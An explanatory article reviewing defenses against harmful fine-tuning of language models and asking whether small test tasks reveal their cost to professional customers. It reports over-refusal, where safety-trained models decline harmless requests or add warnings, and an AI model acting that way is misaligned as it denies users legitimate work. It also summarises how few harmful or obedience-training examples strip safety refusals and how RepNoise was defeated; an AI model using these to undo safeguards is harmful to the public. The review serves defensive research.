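# Do simple test tasks show what defenses against harmful fine-tuning cost in professional use?

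## Harmful fine-tuning and the two scores used to judge a defense

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's refusal of harmful requests, whether or not the user intends it. It became a research topic because companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A provider such as OpenAI first gives a large language model safety training, which uses examples to teach it to decline requests such as those for help with counterfeiting money. A customer then uploads a file of prompts and answers. The provider trains the model further on that file and hosts the result on its own servers, where the customer can query it.

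Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses, including the well-known Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and RepNoise. A defense changes the safety training, the fine-tuning or the finished model, and is meant to keep the model safe after it has been fine-tuned on a customer's data. Most papers judge a defense by two scores: how often the model gives harmful answers afterwards, and how well it does the customer's task. That task is usually a small public exercise, such as sorting news items by topic, which stands in for the work a real customer would pay for.

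### Who controls what

In a survey of the field, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) set out the usual assumptions. The user chooses only the data, while the provider chooses the training method and its settings and may filter or alter the data. Some users are attackers, such as someone who wants to get the provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers come from the provider's own servers. Others are careless and upload data they never checked. Huang, Hu and colleagues consider careless users more common.

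According to the survey, providers don't usually remedy this by repeating the safety training after every customer's job, because it costs too much per request and may damage the skill the customer paid for. So a defense must both keep the model mostly harmless after fine-tuning and let it do the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defense.

The market has since changed somewhat. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). On Tinker, the service that Thinking Machines Lab describes in *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers bring their own training code as well as their own data. A defense that alters the fine-tuning step can't be used if the customer writes that step, though one built into the safety training could still apply. In either case, the customer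 wants the model to learn the job, so it matters as much as before how much a defense interferes with that learning.

### How little it takes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful question-and-answer pairs for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 prohibited requests and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. A separate set of ten examples had no toxic content and only trained the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and to begin its answers by agreeing to the request. Ten passes over these examples raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary public set of instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for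 the safety-trained chat version of Meta's Llama-2-7B.

The training objective makes this less surprising. Fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that minimizes

Σ −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ)

summed over the uploaded examples. In words, it makes the uploaded answers more probable. No term in the sum rewards the model for still refusing anything. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, tracked what happens to the old lessons: as the harmful share of the upload grows, the model fits its safety-training examples less well, and its internal representations of them drift. They take the drift to be the cause, though what they mainly show is that drift and harm rise together.

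Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety. Huang, Hu and Liu fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B with no safety training on clean sentiment labels. The share of its answers flagged as harmful fell from 72.6% to 34.0% because the model had learned to give one-word answers, which are rarely dangerous. When asked how to make counterfeit money, for example, it replied "counterfeit". Huang, Hu and Liu conclude that the effect of harmless data depends on the model and the data. That seems right, although a model with no safety training is a poor test of whether safety weakens, since it had no refusals to lose. They also found that clean data did little to make the safety-trained version less safe on the datasets they tried. Alpaca's answers are full sentences that comply with whatever the prompt asks, which may be why Qi and colleagues found that harmless data did weaken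 safety. If so, the choice of task affects the safety score as well as the usefulness score.

Later work has not settled how much damage harmless data can do. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) rates the damage from unusual but non-toxic examples as comparable to that from a deliberate attack, while Huang and colleagues' survey ranks openly harmful data as the stronger threat when no filter is in place.

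### Computing the scores

Experimenters simulate the upload by mixing harmful examples into the user's task data. The harmful ratio, p, is the share of examples that are harmful. With 1,000 examples and p = 0.1, the file holds 100 harmful examples and 900 task examples. At p = 0, the file is harmless. The harmful examples usually come from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers. *Vaccine* and *Surgery* (2026) use p = 0.1 by default, and *Antibody* (2026) uses 0.2.

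After fine-tuning, the model answers harmful prompts that it never saw in training, and a moderation model (a separate classifier, released with BeaverTails) labels each answer safe or unsafe. The harmful score is then

HS = 100 × (answers flagged unsafe) / (harmful prompts asked)

and lower is better. *Vaccine* uses 500 prompts, *Antibody* 699 and *Surgery* 1,000. These scores don't compare with the rates from Qi and colleagues, who used other prompts, another judge and a stricter threshold. The starting points differ too. Huang, Hu and Liu did their own safety training, with 2,000 examples, and their model scored 48.6 after plain fine-tuning on perfectly clean data. Anyone used to commercial chatbots will find that alarming, but what matters in these papers is the difference between a defended model and an undefended one.

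Fine-tune accuracy (FA) is the percentage of held-out test items from the user's task that the model gets right. The test sets are small. *Antibody* uses 872 items for SST2, 1,000 each for AG News and GSM8K, and 105 for AlpacaEval. The standard error is below one percentage point for 872 items at accuracy near 95%, but about five points for 105 items at a score near 50%. A gap of two or three points between defenses on AlpacaEval may therefore be due to chance.

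One score can change substantially while the other barely changes. In *Vaccine*, increasing p from 0 to 0.2 under plain fine-tuning raised the harmful score on the sentiment task from 48.6 to 60.0, but accuracy stayed between 94.2% and 94.8%, so a customer who tested only the task would not notice the problem.

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA at rank 8 (the setting in *Vaccine*) trains one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, or about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It then adds their product to the original matrix. The survey recommends training all the weights, as *Surgery* does, when a laboratory has the resources, but many don't.

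### Four small tasks and a contract

Four public datasets supply most of the accuracy figures. The prompts and scoring rules below are those of *Vaccine*.

| Task | What the model gets | What it must do | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | A sentence from a film review | Reply only "positive" or "negative" | The right word |
| AG News | A short news item | Choose World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech | The right category |
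| GSM8K | A grade-school math word problem | Reason step by step, then give a number | The right final number, whatever the reasoning |
| AlpacaEval | An open request, such as how to do leg raises | Write a helpful answer | ChatGPT prefers it to the answer of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003 |

For AlpacaEval, the training answers come from GPT-4, and the "accuracy" is a win rate. Scoring on the classification tasks involves no judgment, and an answer must have the right form as well as the right content. One baseline model in *Vaccine*, given a news item about a Bosnian Serb general pleading not guilty to war crimes, got no credit because it wrote a short summary of the case instead of the label "World".

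Suppose a law firm wants a model to draft contract reviews and uploads 2,000 of its lawyers' past reviews. A test prompt contains a forty-page software license and the firm's house rules, and asks for a table showing what each clause does, how far it departs from the firm's usual position, how much that matters, and new wording for anything the client shouldn't sign. Clause 9 caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. Clause 31, twenty pages later, makes the client's own liability unlimited. A draft that describes both clauses correctly but doesn't mention the imbalance between them is a poor review, and string matching won't detect the problem. A senior partner might also accept three very different drafts, so there's no single right answer to match against.

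The example is invented, but customers do ask for roughly this kind of work. Thinking Machines Lab included investment analysis built from public earnings calls when it tested its Inkling 2 Small model for custom training, according to *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Research on defenses seldom tests such work. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists eight datasets researchers use as the harmless part of the upload, and only one, the medical set ChatDoctor, comes from a profession. In an appendix to *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues concede that their four tasks are not what people mainly use language models for.

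### From two scores to a frontier

Each defense, tested on one task, gives a pair of numbers, which is to say a point on a chart with harmful score on one axis and accuracy on the other. One defense beats another outright if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The frontier is what remains after striking out every defense that some other beats outright. These figures are made up:

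| Defense | News labels: HS | News labels: FA | Contract reviews: HS | Contract reviews: % a partner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 55 | 95 | 58 | 62 |
| A | 43 | 93 | 48 | 41 |
| B | 30 | 80 | 33 | 55 |
| C | 45 | 88 | 47 | 57 |

On news labels, A is both less harmful and more accurate than C. Among plain fine-tuning, A and B, none is better than another on both scores, so the choice depends on how much accuracy a provider would give up for safety. Some papers average the two scores instead. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) takes the mean of the task score and the share of harmless answers. By that measure A and B tie at 75, although B makes nearly three times as many labeling errors and A gives many more harmful answers.

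A provider who saw only the news columns would probably choose A, which lowers the harmful score by 12 points and accuracy by only two. On contracts, A loses a third of the acceptable reviews, and B and C both do better than A on both scores. C is on the frontier for contracts, although it looked pointless on news labels.

A defense's place on the frontier can change even among the four usual tasks. One of the baselines in *Vaccine* is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older method that penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier learning. On SST2, EWC had a harmful score of 50.6 and an accuracy of 87.4%. It falls off the frontier because Vaccine did better on both, with 42.8 and 93.0%. On GSM8K, EWC had a harmful score of 51.4 and an accuracy of 5.8%, against 65.0 and 22.4% for Vaccine. That puts EWC on the frontier as the safest option, though its accuracy is too low to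 be useful to a customer. The comparison between tasks is imperfect because the GSM8K runs also used several times as many examples and more passes over them.

If a frontier measured on film reviews can change when the task becomes grade-school math, does either frontier still apply when the task is reviewing a contract, answering a patient or analyzing a company's accounts?

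## How Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and RepNoise work and what they report

Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise change a model before any customer uploads data, so a provider applies the defense once. Lisa changes the fine-tuning itself, so the provider has to apply it again for every job. The published results date from 2024 and early 2025. Most come from Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the models companies sell now. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Booster* that other researchers had found attacks that defeated RepNoise.

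Shared notation makes the four methods easier to compare. As before, θ stands for the model's weights. S(θ) is the safety loss, the average of −log p over examples that pair a harmful prompt with a safe answer. H(θ) is the same average over harmful prompts with harmful answers, and U(θ) is the same average over the customer's examples. A low loss means the model gives those answers a high probability. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, so a training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction.

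### Vaccine

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one long list of numbers (an embedding) into another. Vaccine is a response to the drift described earlier, in which harmful uploads shift the embeddings of the safety examples. Huang and colleagues reasoned that if a model learns to refuse while something is pushing its embeddings off course, it should still refuse after a customer's data has pushed them. Their objective is

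min over θ, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of S(θ, ε)

Here ε is a set of pushes, one added to each layer's output, and ρ caps their combined size. The inner maximization searches for the pushes that most damage the refusals, and the outer minimization trains the weights to refuse despite them.

Finding the worst pushes exactly would be too slow. Huang and colleagues treat the loss as a straight line over short distances, in which case the worst push lies along the gradient. For layer l it is

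ε_l = ρ × g_l / ‖g‖

where g_l is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to that layer's output, and g is all of those gradients together. Each training step therefore takes two passes through the model. One pass computes the pushes from a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers. The other runs the same batch with the pushes switched on and updates the weights. The finished model runs without any pushes. On Llama2-7B this roughly doubled the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds.

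The direction of the pushes matters. In Huang and colleagues' tests, pushes along the gradient gave a harmful score of 49.0 and an accuracy of 93.6%, while one setting of random noise gave 56.0 and 73.8%.

After safety training, the provider merges the LoRA matrices from that stage into the model and trains a new set on the customer's data by plain fine-tuning. For the main test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples from SST2 and BeaverTails, at five harmful ratios (p) from 0 to 0.2. Vaccine averaged a harmful score of 46.44 and an accuracy of 93.4%, compared with 53.24 and 94.4% for plain fine-tuning. Vaccine lowered the harmful score by 9.8 points at p = 0.05 but by only 3.4 at p = 0.2.

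Vaccine might make it harder for a customer to teach the model a new skill. It trains the model to give the same answer when its embeddings move, but learning a skill usually requires embeddings to move and answers to change with them. Vaccine pushes the embeddings only on safety examples, but the same layers also process film reviews and contracts. The results show some sign of this problem. As Huang and colleagues raised ρ from 0.01 to 10, the harmful score fell from 54.4 to 44.2, and accuracy fell from 94.4% to 89.0%.

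In the main test, Vaccine's accuracy was lowest (92.6%) on the clean upload and highest (95.0%) at p = 0.2, where it gave the least protection. Huang and colleagues suggest that the pushes slightly damage performance on the task and that training on harmful data undoes this damage. If so, honest customers would lose the most accuracy. But the accuracy test had only 500 sentences, so some of the 2.4-point rise could be chance.

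Much of the accuracy loss and slowdown may also be avoidable. A variant that computed the pushes only at every hundredth step had about the same harmful score as full Vaccine (51.0 against 50.4), but its accuracy was 95.2% instead of 92.4%, and it trained at almost normal speed.

### Lisa

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simple way to keep a model from forgetting its safety training, which is to alternate between training on safety examples and training on the customer's examples. With 500 steps of each, the harmful score on SST2 was 46.0, compared with 51.6 with no safety steps. But half the computing then goes to safety training the customer didn't ask for. Cutting the safety share to 100 steps in every 1,000 raised the score to 48.4, because the long stretches on customer data moved the weights too far for the short stretches on safety data to bring them back.

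Lisa adds a penalty on distance to each phase:

- Safety phase: minimize S(θ) + (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ_user‖²
- Customer phase: minimize U(θ) + (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ_safe‖²

Here θ_user is the set of weights at the end of the most recent customer phase, and θ_safe is the set at the end of the most recent safety phase. This ρ is unrelated to the one in Vaccine. By default, Lisa trains for 100 steps on safety data, saves the weights, trains for 900 steps on the customer's data, saves them again, and repeats.

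The penalty works like a spring tied to the last saved weights. In the customer phase it pulls back with a force of ρ(θ − θ_safe), which grows with distance. Progress stops where that force balances the pull of the customer's data, that is, where

‖θ − θ_safe‖ = ‖∇U(θ)‖ / ρ

For the same gradient from the data, doubling ρ halves the distance the weights can move in one phase. They can still move far over many cycles, because the penalty is measured from a new point in each cycle.

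Huang and colleagues also prove that the alternation converges to a point where the gradients of S and U cancel out, provided ρ is large enough compared with how sharply the gradients can change. The proof assumes that each phase runs until its own problem is fully solved, whereas in the experiments the phases stop after 100 or 900 steps. The model also doesn't necessarily do both jobs well at a point where the two gradients cancel. So the theorem is a reason to expect stable training, but it doesn't guarantee the customer's accuracy.

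The main test again used Llama2-7B and SST2, but with 5,000 examples and harmful ratios from 0 to 0.3. Lisa's harmful score averaged 39.58, against 48.28 for plain fine-tuning, and its accuracy averaged 94.75%, against 95.32%. Lisa made almost no difference to the harmful score on a clean upload (34.9 against 34.6), but lowered it by ten points at a harmful ratio of 0.3. Training took 8.3% longer and needed about 3 GB more memory. This overhead is modest, but the provider bears it for every customer.

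Of the four methods, Lisa has the most direct way of hindering a new skill. The spring resists every change to the weights, whether the change makes the model more harmful or better at reviewing contracts. Huang and colleagues took the method apart to see what each piece contributed:

| Version, on SST2 | Average HS | Average FA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.28 | 95.32 |
| Alternation without the penalty | 46.12 | 95.18 |
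| Penalty without the safety phases | 32.46 | 87.02 |
| Full Lisa | 39.58 | 94.75 |

The penalty provides most of the protection. Used alone, it keeps the model close to its starting point, and accuracy drops by eight points even on the easy task of telling good reviews from bad. Adding the safety phases restores nearly all of the accuracy but removes about half of the safety gain.

With the alternation in place, a stronger penalty on moving the weights reduced accuracy on SST2 only slightly. Raising ρ, which sets the penalty's strength, from 1 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 40.9 to 36.3 and accuracy from 95.07% to 94.50%. That is encouraging only if other jobs need as small a change to the weights as film reviews do. Grade-school math looks different, since its accuracy varied much more than SST2's with the split between safety and customer steps. If a skill required the model to move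 far from its starting point, the penalty would hinder learning in every customer phase, and the provider would have to lower ρ or pay for more cycles.

### Booster

For Booster, Huang and colleagues looked at what a single training step on harmful data does. They took a safety-trained Llama2-7B and fine-tuned one copy on purely harmful examples and another on SST2. The harmful loss fell steeply in the first copy and rose slightly in the second. They concluded that the fall in harmful loss is what breaks the safety training, and set out to produce a model in which that loss falls slowly. The objective is

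minimize S(θ) + λ [ H(θ) − H(θ′) ], where θ′ = θ − α ∇H(θ) / ‖∇H(θ)‖

The weights θ′ are those the model would have after one simulated step of length α on harmful data. The bracket is therefore the amount by which that step would lower the harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily the training penalizes it. Suppose the harmful loss is 2.0 and a simulated step would bring it down to 1.6. With the default λ of 5, the penalty is 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. If the step would only bring the loss down to 1.9, the penalty is 0.5. (The losses here are made up.)

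Each training step in Booster has three passes:

1. Run a batch of safe answers and compute ∇S(θ).
2. Run a batch of harmful answers and compute ∇H(θ).
3. Move temporarily to θ′, run the same harmful batch and compute ∇H(θ′).

The update then moves the weights against ∇S(θ) + λ(∇H(θ) − ∇H(θ′)). An exact calculation would also need second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a model of this size, so Huang and colleagues leave them out. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, and the customer's fine-tuning took no longer than usual.

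For a short simulated step, the bracket is approximately α‖∇H(θ)‖, so Booster in effect penalizes the steepness of the harmful loss. In one run, Booster raised the harmful loss itself only from 1.58 to 1.74, while ordinary safety training raised it to 3.92. A Booster model therefore starts closer to harmful answers than an ordinary safety-trained model, but moves toward them more slowly when trained on harmful data. Huang and colleagues had also tried raising the harmful loss directly, but training became unstable and the model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt.

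Booster needs both harmful and safe examples, and the default is 5,000 of each. Far fewer harmful examples may be enough, since the harmful score after fine-tuning was 5.1 with 50 of them, although it was 54.0 with 20. These examples came from the same collection as the harmful part of the upload, which makes defending easier than it would be against an attacker who used other material.

Booster's main test fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples from SST2 and BeaverTails, with harmful ratios from 0 to 0.2. With Booster, the harmful score averaged 10.94, against 33.58 for plain fine-tuning, and accuracy averaged 93.03%, against 90.39%. The apparent gain in accuracy has more to do with the baseline than with Booster, as the comparison of all four methods below shows.

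Any hindrance from Booster depends on how much the customer's data moves the weights in the same direction as harmful data. The overlap is probably small for sentiment labels, which are single words. But a typical harmful answer in BeaverTails is a fluent paragraph that does what the prompt asked, and a good contract review is a much longer text of the same kind. If part of what Booster flattens is the general direction of "answer at length and comply", the model might need more training on professional data to get the same improvement. This is a conjecture, since Huang and colleagues didn't measure the overlap for any professional text. Across their four usual tasks, Booster's average accuracy was no lower than that of plain fine-tuning.

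Huang and colleagues' results show that SST2 accuracy is a poor indicator of a bad setting. When λ rose from 20 to 100, the harmful score rose from 5.2 to 77.2, but accuracy barely changed, from 93.46% to 93.58%. They acknowledge that the best settings differ between tasks, but a provider has to choose one setting before it knows what any customer will upload.

### RepNoise

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) addresses a harder problem, in which the attacker has the model's weights because a developer released them or someone stole them. The attacker chooses the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and the defender can't intervene once the attacker has the weights. A defense that works under these conditions would also suit a fine-tuning service, but it can't rely on the provider controlling the training.

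They judge a defense by four conditions. *Resistance* means that an attacker needs many more training steps to make the model harmful. *Stability* means that the model is as useful as before. *Generalization* means that the defense holds against harmful examples it never saw. The condition that matters most to a customer is *trainability*. If the defended model trains for t₁ steps on a harmless task and the undefended model trains for t₂, the two should reach about the same score, with

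|t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. So a defended model should learn as well as an undefended one and roughly as quickly. None of the other three defenses comes with so explicit a requirement about learning.

The training loss has three parts:

loss = stability loss + b × noise loss − a × log(harmful loss)

The stability loss keeps the model good at producing safe answers. The harmful loss is subtracted, so training makes harmful answers less probable. Rosati and colleagues take its logarithm because it could otherwise grow large enough to outweigh the other losses. The noise loss is the distance between the model's internal representations of harmful answers and random Gaussian noise. It is meant to destroy the information needed to produce harmful answers. If training only made those answers improbable, that information could remain in the model, and a little fine-tuning would recover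 it.

The data come in pairs, each with one harmful question, one harmful answer and one refusal. At every step, the algorithm

1. computes the stability loss on the refusals;
2. runs the harmful answers through the model, masking the words they share with the refusals (chiefly the question), so that the model can still understand what it is refusing;
3. measures, at each layer, how well that layer's output predicts the harmful answer and how far it is from fresh random noise;
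4. averages those measurements over the layers and updates the weights.

The main experiments used 10,000 pairs, with a = 1 and b = 0.001. (The paper's equation and its algorithm use opposite Greek letters for the two weights, which could trip up anyone rerunning the method.)

To test resistance, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on up to 10,000 harmful examples with no customer task mixed in. They report the average score from a harmfulness classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a different measure from the harmful score used so far. With 10,000 examples at the lowest of three learning rates, the undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.74, while the RepNoise model's ended at 0.12. In these runs the defender had trained on the same examples the attacker used, but the defense also held in separate runs with examples from the same collection that the defender hadn't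 trained on.

It was fragile in other ways. Fine-tuning on 100 examples from a different set of harmful questions brought the score to 0.74. The strongest of the main attacks succeeded when only the defense's random seed was changed, with a score of 0.75.

#### The trainability test

To test trainability, Rosati and colleagues used five tasks in which the model turns a description into a structured record. In ViGGO, for instance, the model reads a short paragraph about a video game and lists fields such as its name, release year, genres, platforms and whether it runs on Linux. They chose these tasks because Llama-2-7b-chat did badly on them before training and much better afterwards, so there is an improvement that a defense could reduce. The score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words the output shares with the correct record.

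| Task | Subject | Training examples | Undefended, before → after | RepNoise, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | Video games | 5,100 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.20 → 0.83 |
| E2E NLG | Restaurants | 33,500 | 0.20 → 0.74 | 0.25 → 0.74 |
| DART | Mixed | 62,700 | 0.23 → 0.53 | 0.25 → 0.53 |
| CACAPO | Dutch and English news | 15,000 | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.18 → 0.67 |
| Conversational Weather | Weather reports | 25,400 | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.25 |

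The final scores differ by at most 0.01 on every task. This is better evidence of trainability than a similar result on SST2 would be, because the model had to learn an unfamiliar output format and improved a great deal.

But the test covers only part of Rosati and colleagues' own condition, because they compared scores after one pass through the data and didn't report how quickly each model reached those scores. With 5,100 to 62,700 examples, a defended model could have lagged for the first thousand and caught up later, and a customer with only 1,000 examples would notice that lag.

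ROUGE-1 also ignores word order. If a game runs on Linux but not on a Mac, a record that swaps the two answers contains the same words as the correct one and gets full marks. That error might not matter much for video games, but a contract summary that swapped the buyer's and seller's obligations would be useless.

The bigger worry is that the five tasks don't cover the subjects where RepNoise is most likely to interfere with useful learning, if it does so at all. RepNoise destroys information about text that resembles harmful answers, and BeaverTails covers subjects such as violent crime, drug abuse and theft. A toxicologist's case notes, a criminal lawyer's files and a bank's fraud reports overlap with that material, but restaurants and weather reports have almost nothing in common with it.

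Results from another of the paper's tests suggest a problem of this kind. Rosati and colleagues gave the models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a request to define a bomb. Llama-2-7b-chat fully answered 88.1% of them before RepNoise and 71.4% after. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, in which the model gave some of the answer along with a warning or an objection. A doctor asking about lethal doses might well get a partial refusal too.

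The harmless training could also weaken the defense. A 1,000-example attack brought the RepNoise model to 0.08 on the harmfulness scale, but to 0.27 if the model had first learned the CACAPO task.

#### RepNoise on the usual tasks

Rosati and colleagues didn't test RepNoise on SST2, AG News or GSM8K. Other papers' figures for those tasks come from reruns, such as those by Huang and colleagues for *Booster*. In their SST2 runs, RepNoise had an average harmful score of 31.02 over the five harmful ratios, only slightly lower than the 33.58 for plain fine-tuning, and an accuracy of 92.38%. They also ran it on AG News and GSM8K. For GSM8K with 10% harmful data, one of their tables gives a harmful score of 16.6 and an accuracy of 16.1%, but another gives 23.8 and 13.5%.

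The starting model may partly explain the weak result on SST2. Huang and colleagues started with a Llama2-7B that had no safety training, whereas RepNoise is meant to preserve a model's existing refusals. In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on the same kind of model and found that the defense failed. After an attack with 10,000 examples, the model scored 0.63, against 0.71 with no defense.

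Rosati and colleagues, in turn, found that Vaccine helped a little against their own attack with 1,000 examples at the lowest learning rate and hardly at all against anything stronger. Neither rerun proves that the other team's defense is bad. Vaccine is designed for uploads that are mostly harmless, but Rosati and colleagues attacked it with files that were entirely harmful.

### All four methods under the same conditions

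Booster's harmful score of 10.94 is not directly comparable with Vaccine's 46.44, because the undefended models' scores also differed widely. After plain fine-tuning on a clean SST2 upload, the harmful score was 48.6 in the Vaccine experiments, 34.6 in the Lisa experiments and 1.3 in the Booster experiments. The three sets of experiments used different amounts of safety data (2,000, 10,000 and 5,000 examples, respectively) and different training settings, which probably explains most of the difference.

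Huang and colleagues compare the four defenses more fairly in *Booster*, running them all on SST2 with the same model and the same uploads. The last column of this table averages their accuracy figures for the four harmful ratios above zero.

| Method | HS, average of five ratios | FA, clean upload | FA, average with harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.6 | 81.5 | 92.6 |
| Lisa | 21.9 | 86.9 | 92.2 |
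| RepNoise | 31.0 | 90.3 | 92.9 |
| Vaccine | 28.2 | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Booster | 10.9 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Averaged over all five ratios, Booster has the lowest harmful score and the highest accuracy, so it is the only method on the frontier. The comparison and the settings for every method come from the paper that introduces Booster, which is normal but tends to favor the new method.

When the upload contains any harmful data, all five methods score within about 1.3 points of one another on accuracy, which is too close to distinguish reliably on a test of 872 sentences. With a clean upload, their scores span 11 points, and every defense scores higher than no defense. This is strange because defenses against harmful training have no obvious way to teach a model about film reviews, so something must be lowering the undefended model's accuracy.

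Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Their figures fit that explanation. When harmful examples replaced 50 of the 1,000 film reviews, the accuracy of plain fine-tuning rose from 81.5% to 91.7%. The harmful examples contain nothing about film reviews, but they could teach a model to stop refusing. If that is what happened, the clean-upload column mostly measures how quickly each model stopped refusing. It can't be used to measure how much a defense hinders a customer who wants to teach the model something new, because the undefended baseline did poorly on a task that should have been easy.

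## Three views of what a utility score should measure

Accuracy on film reviews can mislead in this way, and researchers disagree about what the second score in these papers should measure. They usually show their view through their choice of tests and only occasionally argue for it. Some treat a few small public tasks as enough to judge a defense. Others want many more tasks, or a benchmark of general ability. One could also hold that a provider can learn how much less useful a defense makes a model to a doctor or a lawyer only by fine-tuning on medical or legal data.

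### The case for small public tasks

Huang and colleagues' survey gives two reasons for using SST2: it reflects one potential use of fine-tuning, and anyone can download it. Neither reason implies that film reviews can stand in for every customer's work. An appendix on how to run such experiments discusses which task to use, but says only that papers differ widely and that GSM8K, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench (a set of open-ended conversations that a language model grades) are common choices.

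A fuller case for simple tasks starts with the cost of grading. In one table, *Antibody* compares five methods on GSM8K at six harmful ratios with three random seeds, which takes 90 fine-tuning runs. A short program can grade all the answers for free. If each of those 90 models wrote 100 contract reviews instead, lawyers would have to read 9,000 reviews. Even AlpacaEval, which uses a commercial model as the judge, was expensive enough that *Antibody* used one seed for it instead of three.

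Small tasks can also rule out a defense. If a model with a given defense can't learn to sort news items, it is unlikely to learn contract law. On this argument, a good score is much weaker evidence than a bad one, but small tasks are still useful because they are easy to run and can eliminate bad defenses.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the older method that penalizes changes to important weights, is the best example. Huang and colleagues compared it with Vaccine on Llama2-7B, using 1,000 examples of which 5% were harmful:

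| Accuracy after fine-tuning, % | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.8 | 89.2 | 23.4 |
| Vaccine | 93.0 | 89.2 | 22.4 |
| EWC | 87.4 | 66.8 | 5.8 |

On a smaller model, OPT-2.7B, EWC labeled only 11.6% of news items correctly, compared with 81.0% for plain fine-tuning.

On the most harmful SST2 upload, in which one-fifth of the data was harmful, EWC had a lower harmful score than Vaccine but was also less accurate, at 80.6% against 95.0%. EWC's harmful score was 50.6 on both this upload and the clean one, while Vaccine's rose from 42.4 on the clean upload to 56.6. Anyone who compared only the harmful scores on the most harmful upload would have preferred EWC.

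EWC probably looked so steady because it hardly let the model change. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues applied EWC to a model that already had Vaccine. At the strongest penalty, the harmful score on SST2 was 43.0, almost the same as the 43.8 before any fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 17.6% to 54.4%, compared with 93.8% without EWC. The model thus gained 36.8 points with EWC, or 48% of the 76.2 points it gained without it. This percentage is the *retained gain*, the improvement from fine-tuning under a defense divided by the improvement from plain fine-tuning. On GSM8K it was only 22%.

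Accuracy also revealed a problem with random noise. When Huang and colleagues replaced Vaccine's calculated pushes with strong random ones, the harmful score fell to 16.6, far below anything Vaccine achieved in that comparison, but accuracy on SST2 was 46.6%, slightly worse than chance. *Panacea* similarly reports that random changes to the weights of an already fine-tuned model made it safe again but damaged its performance on the customer's task.

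So the small tasks do rule out some bad defenses, but the EWC result shows that the choice of task matters a lot. EWC lowered accuracy by 7 points on SST2, which a cautious provider might accept, but it eliminated three-quarters of the accuracy on GSM8K, which no customer would accept. A researcher who tested only on SST2's film reviews could have kept EWC.

#### Can readers compare the results?

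Supporters of the usual tasks also value them because different papers can report the same measurements. But Hossain and colleagues found that over 60% of 24 recent defenses had been tested on a combination of datasets used for no other defense.

Results on the same task aren't always comparable either. With 1,000 examples and a harmful ratio of 0.05, plain fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B reached 23.4% on GSM8K in the Vaccine experiments and 11.8% in the *Antibody* experiments. The Vaccine runs made 50 passes over the data and the *Antibody* runs made 20, which may explain much of the gap.

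Even the direction of an effect can change between studies. On SST2 with 20% harmful data, Huang and colleagues found Vaccine safer than plain fine-tuning, with a harmful score of 56.6 against 60.0. In the *Antibody* rerun, which used the same model, task and harmful ratio but different safety training, Vaccine was less safe, at 44.2 against 36.3. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found surprising variation in safety results after apparently trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup.

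Shared tasks therefore help most when one team reruns all the competing methods. Even on a shared task, readers can't compare two defenses using scores reported in different papers.

#### The habit in 2026

Most researchers who choose these tasks now do so because earlier researchers did. *Antibody* (March 2026) uses SST2, AG News, GSM8K and AlpacaEval, citing previous work as the reason. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) gives the same reason for using SST2, AG News and GSM8K.

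Two papers from May 2026 use test tasks that are somewhat closer to professional work than film reviews are, though still far from the work of a hospital or a bank. *GradShield* (2026) tests on AG News, GSM8K, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. *SPARD* (2026) uses GSM8K with extra math data, and OpenBookQA, which is also about science.

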